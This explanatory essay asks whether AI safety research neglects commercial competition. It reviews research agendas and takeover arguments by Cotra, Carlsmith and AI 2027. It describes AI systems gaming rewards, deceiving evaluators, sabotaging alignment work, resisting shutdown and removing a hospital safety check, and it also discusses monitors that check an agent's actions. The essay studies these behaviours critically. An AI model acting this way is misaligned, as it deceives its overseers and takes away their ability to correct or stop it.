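# Do AI safety researchers neglect competition between AI companies?

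## The charge of neglect and how to test it

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the research is technical work on the systems themselves. Critics say researchers doing this work assume a careful developer with time to spare, while real developers race each other, need revenue and feel pressure to release. If the critics are right, some researchers are developing methods that no company will use.

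### Threat models and alignment research

A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, including who or what does the harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. The term comes from computer security, where engineers work out who might attack a system before they design its defences. In a slide talk, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah divides a threat model into two parts. A development model describes how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model describes how that system leads to catastrophe. Shah argues that solutions will apply to real systems only if researchers have a good development model. His example of a development model is gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. The dispute over neglect is largely about whether a development model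 should also include who does the training, against which rivals, and by what date.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is a problem because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model can learn to earn the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Alignment researchers look for training methods that avoid this, devise tests that expose it, and study the inner workings of models for signs of it. None of this work protects anyone until a developer adopts it, which here means using a safety technique or rule in the models it trains and releases.

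### The frontier developers at the end of 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the four leaders. Meta and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, train models that are not far behind.

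The gaps between the leading companies are small. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI drew level at about 174 before the end of the month, according to Parekh (2026, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*). On a separate index, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google close behind.

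Below the top two, the rankings change within weeks. In early September Artificial Analysis had ranked Meta third and Google seventh. Long leads have also become rare. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A leader that spends an extra three months on safety work can therefore expect at least one rival to have caught up with it or passed it by the time it finishes.

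Frontier companies also face competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually at low cost. Mantell and Stewart place the best of these six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that if cheap models stay close enough, customers will treat all models as interchangeable and the frontier companies' profit margins will collapse.

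Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to spend roughly eleven times a year's revenue on computing power. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, against revenue of $81 billion a year at its current rate, and OpenAI's at about $750 billion, against revenue heading for about $70 billion a year. The two companies charge the same list price for their top models, so neither can easily pass the cost of a slower or more cautious product on to customers.

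The industry structure consists of how many developers there are, how close they are to each other, how they earn money, and which rules they must follow.

### Four terms for commercial pressure

Race dynamics are the tendency of rivals to cut safety effort because each fears falling behind. For example, a company might shorten its safety tests from six weeks to two because a competitor has announced a launch. OpenAI warned in its Charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. In the game that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes, players chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind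 leaned more towards the unsafe option. Because the players had no engineers, customers or lawyers, the result supports the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength in a company.

A race can also damage safety research even if nobody decides to cut it. Many researchers hope AI systems will help with safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if progress runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each system before a stronger one replaces it. Fierce competition also draws people and computing power towards making models more capable.

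Deployment pressure is commercial or political pressure to release or use a model before safety work is finished. A company faces it when it has promised investors a product by autumn and its testers ask for another month. Rivals often cause deployment pressure, but a company with no rivals and large debts would face it too. Martin describes pressure from the stock market, where investors can punish company leaders for going slowly, even if those leaders sincerely want to. AI shares fell in September 2026 after several of those leaders called for a slowdown. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant traced possible catastrophes to "corner-cutting on safety, pressures to deploy" and pressure to move faster.

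An alignment tax is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in building the safer version of a system. If a safety check makes a coding assistant a fifth slower, the lost speed is the tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum for AI safety and related subjects, describes two extremes. With no tax, developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless, so developers can only choose between an unaligned system and none. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises Christiano's two responses to a tax between these extremes, which are to get developers to accept it, by persuading or coordinating them, or to find methods that lower it. Researchers can work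 on lowering the tax without a theory of competition, but they need one to say whether developers will accept what remains.

In a collective action problem, each party does better by not restraining itself, even though all would be better off if everyone showed restraint. Two companies face this problem if both would prefer long safety tests but run short ones because neither trusts the other to wait. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this could spread through an industry if one company reduces testing to release sooner and the others match it. All of them would then spend less on safety than they wanted, while their relative positions would stay about the same. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

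### Three claims inside the charge

Some critics say the market has too much influence on safety research, which is a different complaint from the charge that researchers neglect the market. *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), an essay in the magazine The Gradient, objects that commercial incentives shape which problems alignment researchers take up. The forum post *A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that companies have obvious reasons to steer idealistic researchers towards safety work that also improves products. Researchers can both neglect the market and be influenced by it, since those who never think about commercial incentives may be easier to steer.

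The charge of neglect itself bundles three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The omission claim is that researchers leave competition out of their threat models. Anyone can check it by reading the field's work and measuring how much of it deals with competition.

The charge of neglect can mean that safety researchers are wrong to leave out competition between AI companies. A technical researcher may leave competition to colleagues who study policy, just as an engineer can design a seat belt without a theory of the car market, unless considering competition would have changed the technical work. For example, a researcher who knew that developers would have only weeks to install a safeguard might design a different one.

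The prediction claim is that neglecting competition makes researchers wrong about which safety work companies will use. Settling it requires looking beyond research papers to what safety work companies have adopted, refused or dropped, and why.

Researchers might omit competition and still predict correctly which methods companies will adopt, perhaps because the best methods also happen to be cheap, or they might write about it at length and predict badly. Adoption is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a technique that companies adopt can still leave the world worse off. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for society, because other people bear much of the harm.

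### Left out, held fixed, modelled

The omission claim is better tested by looking at what competition does in a paper's argument than by checking whether the paper mentions it. A threat model can leave competition out, treat it as fixed background, or model it, which means letting it vary and change the conclusion. Mentions are a poor test because a paper can open with a sentence about the AI race and then present an argument that assumes a single developer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also observes that competitive pressure often works through other steps in a catastrophe, such as weaker evaluation or earlier deployment, so a threat model may include its effects without a heading for it.

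In an invented example, a company trains an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, to write and run the company's software. Training rewards the agent when its code passes automatic tests, so it learns to pass them by any means, including hiding faults. Later the company lets the agent maintain its security systems, and the company loses control when the agent switches off whatever would expose it. The proposed remedy is a monitor, a second program that checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect, which slows the agent down.

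The argument leaves out competition. It involves only one company, which has no deadline or customers. A researcher would naturally conclude from it that they should build a more accurate monitor.

A further version of the argument adds that a rival is three months behind, so the company has three months for safety work. The deadline matters, because a monitor that takes a year to build is useless. The researcher concludes that the monitor must be quick to build and cheap to run. But this version holds competition fixed, because nothing that the company, its rival or a government does in the argument can lengthen or shorten the three months.

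To model competition, let the rival respond. Suppose that a monitor saves each company $3 billion a year in expected losses from accidents. If only one company runs a monitor, customers worth $5 billion a year leave it for the faster, unmonitored product. If both run one, or neither does, no customers move. The company's yearly result, in billions of dollars, is then:

| | Rival keeps its monitor | Rival drops its monitor |
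|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps its monitor** | 3 | −2 |
| **Company drops its monitor** | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by dropping the monitor. The rival is in the same position, so both drop it and earn nothing, when they could have earned $3 billion each. This collective action problem disappears if the rival's product is so far behind that only $2 billion worth of customers would move, or if running an agent without a monitor brings a fine of more than $2 billion. In either case, both companies keep their monitors. In general, a company keeps the monitor when *s* + *f* > *c*, where *s* is the saving from fewer accidents, *f* the fine and *c* the value of the customers at stake. With the same agent and monitor, the catastrophe happens in some industries and not in others.

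The three versions lead to different expectations about adoption. A threat model that leaves out competition doesn't by itself predict which techniques developers will adopt. Researchers who write one usually have to assume, without saying so, that developers will use what works. If that is true, the most effective techniques should spread.

If a threat model holds competition fixed, whether developers adopt a safety technique depends on how much it burdens them. Shlegeris (2025) reasons this way in *Ten people on the inside* about a rushed developer in which only a handful of staff worry about catastrophe. Their safety measures must need little computing power and cause colleagues little trouble, or the company will reverse them. Under such a model, less burdensome techniques should spread, more burdensome ones should fail, and the burden developers will accept should stay the same.

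If a threat model lets competition vary, whether a company uses a technique can change even if the technique and its price don't. The company may adopt the technique, drop it when a rival catches up, and take it up again when a law or a large customer demands it.

The three versions' predictions often coincide. All three predict that companies will adopt a safety technique that also makes a product sell better, so its adoption is weak evidence of who understood the industry. Techniques and rules that burden a company without attracting customers provide better evidence, especially if the company kept or abandoned them after its rivals had acted.

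## Technical research agendas that set competition aside

A research agenda sets out the problems its authors think most need work and how they would try to solve them. Agendas guide newcomers to a field, so they are a good place to check whether safety researchers neglect competition between AI companies. Two agendas, a widely cited paper from 2016 and Google DeepMind's agenda from 2025, treat competition differently.

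### A designer who means well

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents. In their definition, an accident happens when a human designer has some objective in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, may be unable to check the right one often enough, or may have trained the system on poor data. The authors, one of whom, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, describe five problems with the help of an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

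- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for an office free of mess, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people can't check every object it picks up.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
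- **Distributional shift.** It learned its job in factories, and the harsh chemicals that worked there cause damage in an office.

The proposed remedies are technical. For example, a designer could limit side effects by penalising the robot for changing its surroundings. But a crude penalty would also lead the robot to try to stop everyone else from changing anything, so the paper discusses ways to isolate the changes the robot itself causes.

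All five problems concern a designer who wants a safe robot and doesn't know how to build one. The paper counts carelessness in training as a cause of accidents, but none of the five problems deals with why a designer would be careless, for instance because a rival is about to launch. The designer never has to choose between protecting the vase and selling the robot this year. Amodei and colleagues discuss negative externalities, the economists' term for harm to outsiders, but the outsiders they mean are the people around the robot, and their remedy is a robot that understands those people's interests. They "strongly support" work on economics and policy, but they list it as a separate subject and leave competition out of their own argument.

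### Safeguards that failed in use

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the five problems and looked for real deployments that fitted them. The latest references in this short workshop paper date from 2020.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate safe exploration with two fatal car crashes. In one, in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber had a safeguard against inattentive operators, since managers could review how operators had behaved. According to Raji and Dobbe, the US crash investigators found that managers rarely did so, and they blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A more accurate monitoring system would have made no difference if managers didn't look at it.

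The other crash, in Florida in May 2016, involved a Tesla whose Autopilot failed to recognise a truck and didn't brake. The driver could have overridden the system but relied on it too heavily. The investigators also criticised how the car used the steering wheel to check that its driver was paying attention. Engineers can fix that, but only if they study how drivers behave once a car seems to drive itself.

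Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, which exposed customers' private records in a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Customers could sue because American law protects video records unusually well. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have given up the gain in accuracy without that law. Like the fine in the earlier example of two companies and their monitors, the law made the harmful choice expensive.

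One example used to argue for scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so the system was trained on official guidelines and journal articles. US regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital closed the project before any doctor had used the tool to treat a patient.

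Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers focus on what a developer controls and rely on an "assumption of benevolent designer intent". Their cases show that managers, drivers and courts can decide whether a safeguard works. The cases are weaker evidence about competition, because Raji and Dobbe don't trace the neglect at Uber to a rival, and Watson failed for lack of data. The cases are also hand-picked and illustrate only three problems, so they can't show how common such failures are.

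Other critics have since made the broader point. At a 2024 workshop, the philosopher Seth Lazar called for combining technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power (Stanford HAI, 2024). In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) made this criticism of the International AI Safety Report.

### A deadline without rivals

The Google DeepMind agenda has a much fuller account of the conditions in which developers work. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system at least as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They look only at harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, and sort the risks into four areas:

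- **Misuse.** A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, such as a hacker who attacks a power station with its help.
- **Misalignment.** The system knowingly does something harmful that its developer didn't intend, such as giving a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong.
- **Mistakes.** The system causes harm without knowing it, such as overloading a power line because nobody told it that the line needed repair.
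- **Structural risks.** Harm arises from the interaction of many people, firms or systems, with no single one at fault.

The agenda covers misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, to keep most of them from becoming severe. They make a partial exception for military uses, where competitive pressure could lead to deployment despite the risks. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't easily supply.

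Shah and colleagues discuss a race between AI developers in a passage on governance, not among their examples of structural risk, which range from AI companions that distract people to a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy. There, they acknowledge that one company's restraint may achieve little if a reckless developer races ahead. They call governance "equally if not more important" than technical work, but set it aside because their subject is one company's approach.

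Time pressure, by contrast, shapes the whole agenda. The authors find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and that AI systems that automate research will then speed up progress. They therefore want "anytime" methods, which a developer can put in place quickly whenever they are needed. So they favour methods that fit the way companies already train models over ones that offer stronger guarantees but may not be ready. They still think longer-term work, such as mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification, deserves investment.

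Securing a model against theft can slow down development, and restricting what it will do can block legitimate uses. Shah and colleagues would therefore test for dangerous capabilities first and add heavier protection once the tests show it is needed. To keep monitoring affordable, they suggest having a cheap system check everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a more expensive one. They also want researchers to measure how much usefulness a developer gives up for each gain in safety, for instance when an AI agent has to ask its user before doing anything irreversible.

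A researcher with only three months to build a monitor would reason in much the same way. The DeepMind deadline comes mainly from forecasts of technical progress, and the agenda treats it as fixed, whatever rivals or governments do. The agenda mentions competition, but its conclusions don't depend on competition.

### Who uses a safety technique, and for what

Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argues that no area of technical safety research is certain to help humanity, because the effect of an idea depends on who uses it. A model that obeys its users will also help them build a dangerous AI system. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers improve it faster, which could intensify a race. Companies also use advances in alignment almost immediately to ship products sooner, so these advances nearly always bring powerful AI closer. Critch wants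 technical researchers to work out explicitly how others will apply their ideas.

The post draws on about fifteen years of observing the field and offers no data. Critch's examples show that nobody can estimate whether safety research is harmful on balance without asking who will use a technique and under what pressure. They don't show that it is harmful on balance, since a technique that people can misuse may still do far more good than harm. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes one such pressure, which resembles the "dangerous valley" of systems that are safe enough to sell but not yet safe for everyone else.

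Some technical methods may be more exposed to this problem than others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they see no reason in principle why alignment must do so. To reduce the risk, they recommend good governance and work on robustness and on AI control, which limits the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. If they are right, a researcher who expects careless or hostile users should choose different technical work from one who expects careful users.

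### The division of labour

Defenders of the agendas can reply that limiting a paper's scope does not mean denying that competition matters. Both papers say that governance or policy matters but is outside their scope. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* likewise covers only technical means while acknowledging that the subject is larger. Specialists in every field divide their labour, and the people best able to design a monitor may not be good at negotiating an agreement between companies.

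Technical work also sometimes has to come before regulation, since governments can't require a monitor that nobody has invented. Similarly, Shah and colleagues argue that if researchers learn to align models to any target they choose, regulators will be able to hold models to loosely worded rules as well as precise ones.

This defence depends on other people working on competition, and some are. The DeepMind paper cites studies of AI races from 2016 and 2018, and Critch has written elsewhere about catastrophes that emerge from competition among many companies and AI systems. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, alongside its technical work on alignment, it would pursue shared standards with other frontier developers and international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

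Google DeepMind has also returned to part of what its agenda left out. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10 million from the company and several partners for outside research on safety when many AI agents interact. The company describes its previous decade of work as focused on individual models. The new money is for studying how AI agents affect one another, rather than how the companies that build them affect one another.

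Several research proposals from 2026 make a similar move:

- *Institutional AI* (2026) starts from the premise that alignment can't depend on what happens inside a strategically capable agent. It proposes public rules for agents, with detectors for violations, penalties and permanent logs.
- *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) treats the rules of a market as part of alignment, because they can make some behaviour by AI traders profitable and other behaviour costly.
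- *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) holds an AI agent's objective fixed and examines how market prices affect its incentive to divert capacity from its owner's purposes.

These proposals include the economic incentives that the older agendas left out. However, those incentives act mainly on AI agents, so the proposals are of little help in predicting what a company will do when a rival drops a safeguard.

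A division of labour also requires that the two halves can be done separately, and the defence is weaker on this point. Shah and colleagues concede that protection against misuse works only if all frontier developers adopt it, since an attacker turned away by one company can go to another. With open-weight models only months behind, one company's safeguard may not delay a determined attacker for long. A researcher who took this seriously might put more effort into another item on the DeepMind list, using AI to repair weaknesses in vital infrastructure before attackers find them. Those repairs protect people whichever model an attacker uses.

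Some researchers already choose methods with adoption in mind. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a technique with a low alignment tax (which it calls a "safety tax"). The method it tests adds synthetic documents to a model's pretraining data. This requires no new algorithm and appears to affect general capabilities only marginally.

Adam Gleave goes further in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025), arguing that with many developers and little regulation, safety techniques should be so good that everyone wants them. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. No law requires the method, but a developer that didn't use it would fall behind.

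Gleave also thinks researchers can change the competition. Many customers would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about having finished a task, but they can't now see how models compare on this. Publishing the comparison could make safety a selling point. In the example of the two companies, fewer customers would then leave for the product without a monitor. Comparing models this way is technical work, but researchers who treat competition as fixed have little reason to start it. The division of labour is therefore a better reason for the scope of the two agendas than for ignoring competition when choosing methods.

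### From agenda to adoption

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not explain how developers would come to use the research, and so assumes that they will use what works. The Uber crash is evidence against this assumption, because the company had a safeguard and hardly used it.

The DeepMind agenda supports a more detailed forecast, in which cheap methods that fit existing training reach products first, costly security measures follow when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and methods that need long research arrive late or not at all. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar still recommend the 2025 agenda as the best statement of the DeepMind team's vision, but write that they now "focus more on landing things in production". Getting a method adopted therefore takes separate work, even within one company.

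The methods could be easy to adopt and still not be good enough. *The Artificiality of Alignment* questions whether techniques that companies develop while trying to make money are suited to averting catastrophe. A developer that adopts only methods that fit its existing training could have many safeguards but lack one it needs.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind warn of a "race to the bottom on safety", but their forecast also leaves out the most important effects of competition. Their agenda gives no way to estimate how many safeguards a company will keep once its rivals have dropped theirs, or which ones it would drop first.

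## Takeover arguments that take the race as given

Takeover arguments are meant to explain why the problems listed in research agendas matter. They describe, step by step, how AI systems could take power from people. Three well-known arguments, published between 2021 and 2025, all mention a race between developers. Testing whether they neglect competition means asking whether their conclusions would change if the race changed.

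### A company that never pauses

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, asked what would happen if AI companies took only the obvious precautions. By transformative AI, Cotra meant AI powerful enough to cause an explosion in science and technology. The argument is conditional. AI systems are more likely than not to take over, Cotra concluded, if three assumptions hold:

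- **Racing forward.** Companies train the most powerful models they can and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
- **Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far.** In this training method, a model attempts many kinds of difficult task, such as writing software or playing games, and earns rewards based on people's judgements and other measures of performance. Cotra assumes that larger models and harder tasks are all the method needs to produce AI that can do frontier research by itself.
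- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations but do only the most basic things to prevent a takeover.

Cotra finds the assumption about training plausible, but doesn't claim that companies will race or neglect the danger. Assuming that they do lets her set aside arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, and study what would happen if they did very little.

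In Cotra's story, an imaginary company called Magma trains a model called Alex:

1. Magma trains Alex to do well at a wide range of tasks and to behave in ways that human evaluators consider safe.
2. The training turns Alex into a creative planner that can pursue long-term goals in unfamiliar situations.
3. Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training, how Magma decides its rewards, and what its evaluators tend to get wrong.
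4. Because the evaluators make predictable mistakes, Alex can earn the most reward by always appearing safe and deceiving them whenever that scores better. Cotra calls this playing the training game.
5. Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on research. They transform the world so quickly that people lose track of what they are doing. Seizing control then becomes the best way for Alex to secure its rewards, or to achieve almost any other goal.

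If Magma caught an early attempt, it would probably respond with a large negative reward. Cotra expects this would teach Alex to be more patient.

Real models have since cheated on their evaluations. Cotra and other investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and found that the agents had developed a "universal cheat". This makes step 4 more credible, though cheating on a test falls far short of seizing power.

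Steps 2 and 5 depend most on the racing assumption. If Magma stopped at a model that imitates what a person would do, or one that is highly capable only in a narrow field, it would have no all-purpose planner, and its models couldn't defeat humanity even if they tried. Steps 1, 3 and 4 could still happen in a weaker form, since a model can learn to flatter its evaluators even if the company has no rivals, but the harm would be limited as long as people could still shut the model down.

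If Magma instead paused after training Alex but before releasing it, the pause would block step 5 only while it lasted. How much it helped would depend on how Magma used the time. Cotra mentions methods that might stop a model from playing the training game, such as giving feedback on its internal computation as well as on its answers. When Cotra wrote, nobody had used these methods to train a leading model. Without a race, researchers would have more time to make them work, but the methods might still fail.

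Two of the three assumptions are also connected. Cotra notes that if companies do race, the assumption of naive safety effort could turn out to be more or less accurate too. A slower race might therefore weaken both.

Cotra's argument holds competition fixed. Magma has no named rivals, and nothing in the five steps makes it speed up or slow down. Outside the story, Cotra explains why a race is likely. If enormously powerful AI is possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to build it, and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. This is a reason to take the assumption of a race seriously, but it doesn't let us work out when the pressure would be strong or weak.

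### Six premises and one mixed probability

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discussed competition at greater length. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would permanently take power from humanity and so cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

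Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives the running total.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
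| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, though trying low and high values for the premises gave answers from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises.

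Premise 3 combines the engineering question of how hard it is to build a powerful system that won't seek power with the business question of whether developers would find an unsafe system attractive enough to release. In explaining the 40%, Carlsmith mentions the difficulty of controlling what a system aims for, but also "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" and differences in how cautious developers are. Regulation, legal liability and the fear of a public backlash discourage developers from releasing unsafe systems.

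Suppose competition becomes fiercer, so that more developers are willing to release systems they have doubts about, and premise 3 rises from 40% to 60%. The total becomes:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.077

The estimated risk rises by half, from about 5.1% to about 7.7%, although the technical problem is no harder. It would rise by the same amount if competition stayed the same and alignment turned out to be harder. Regulators could help if the cause were fiercer competition, while harder alignment would call for more research, but the single figure doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

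Premise 3 can be split into *d*, the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, and *t*, the chance that, if so, the unsafe ones tempt developers. Its probability is then *d* × *t*. With invented numbers, if *d* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.5, the product is 40%, and fiercer competition could raise it to 60% by pushing *t* up to 0.75. If *d* is 0.5 and *t* is 0.8, the product is also 40%, but even raising *t* to 1 would bring it only to 50% and the total to about 6.4%. How much a worse race matters therefore depends on the values of *d* and *t*, which Carlsmith doesn't give separately.

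A fiercer race would affect other premises too. Under premise 4, Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to start using risky systems and others to feel pressure to do the same "or get left behind". If the probability of premise 4 also rose, from 65% to 75%, the overall probability would reach about 8.9%.

Carlsmith also describes race dynamics in which each company's risk-taking pushes its rivals to take more risks. Even if the cautious companies refuse to follow, the least cautious developers may end up with the most powerful systems.

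But Carlsmith doubts that this loop is inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they don't all race to the bottom on safety, perhaps because regulation, liability and customers prevent it. Accidents are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions more in cancelled orders. And a developer has little reason to release a system that obviously fails to do what people want. Carlsmith worries more about systems that perform well in every test and are therefore hard to resist.

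Carlsmith models competition by letting its strength vary and explaining how that changes the risk. He does this in the prose, so readers who see only the six percentages could easily mistake premise 3 for a purely technical estimate.

### The fork in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues present the race as a story. They follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over its research. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. OpenBrain's rivals start three to nine months behind it. In early 2027 China steals one of its models, and by September the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

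By then OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and it is secretly trying to build a successor that will serve its own goals. OpenBrain's researchers notice that copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs their workings, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Tools that examine its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception. The evidence is not conclusive, but the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to an older model. The company's leaders worry that China would take the lead if only OpenBrain paused.

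In October a whistleblower leaks the team's concerns to the press. The US government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain adjusts its written rules for the model and retrains it a little, which makes the warning signs disappear without fixing the problem. The company has about ten human alignment researchers and 300,000 copies of Agent-4, and it ignores the researchers' urgent memos. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. When China offers major concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The race continues, and the AI systems eventually kill all humans.

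In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question the copies separately, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read.

That readability comes with a large alignment tax. Safer-1 makes AI research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead. The president then makes five trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but its leaders feel unable to slow down, so they choose an alignment method that they expect to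 be quick and to reduce performance only slightly.

AI 2027 does model competition. OpenBrain can build its safer model partly because the government has changed the industry structure, while DeepCent, in a weaker position, settles for a less demanding fix. But competition doesn't explain why the two endings diverge. The committee has the same evidence and the same two-month lead in both, and the outcome changes because two members switch sides. The scenario mentions public pressure and fear of misalignment as reasons to slow down, but both are also present in the race ending. It shows how much the decision matters, but not what would make a real committee vote one way or the other.

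AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) varies the race more directly by putting two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. A participant in a research training programme wrote this follow-up with help from the *AI 2027* team. In the scenario, executives at the three companies argue about whether to give engineers more time, but decide against it because they need revenue and investment. One company's new agent removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The company then raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%.

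Close competition also has an advantage in this version. The US government can shut down Agent-4 more easily because a rival company has another capable model, which the government also uses to test Agent-4. However, AI Futures Project changes other things too. Agent-4 resists being shut down, alignment is slightly easier, and the government is somewhat more competent, so the differences between the two stories can't all come from the number of competitors.

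### What the authors revised and what has happened since

The date in the title was never a confident prediction. *AI 2027* later clarified that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AI that matches or exceeds people across the board, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 it added a year and a half to its median forecast for when AI could do all of a top company's coding. In December 2025 it corrected a mistake in a graph of AI progress.

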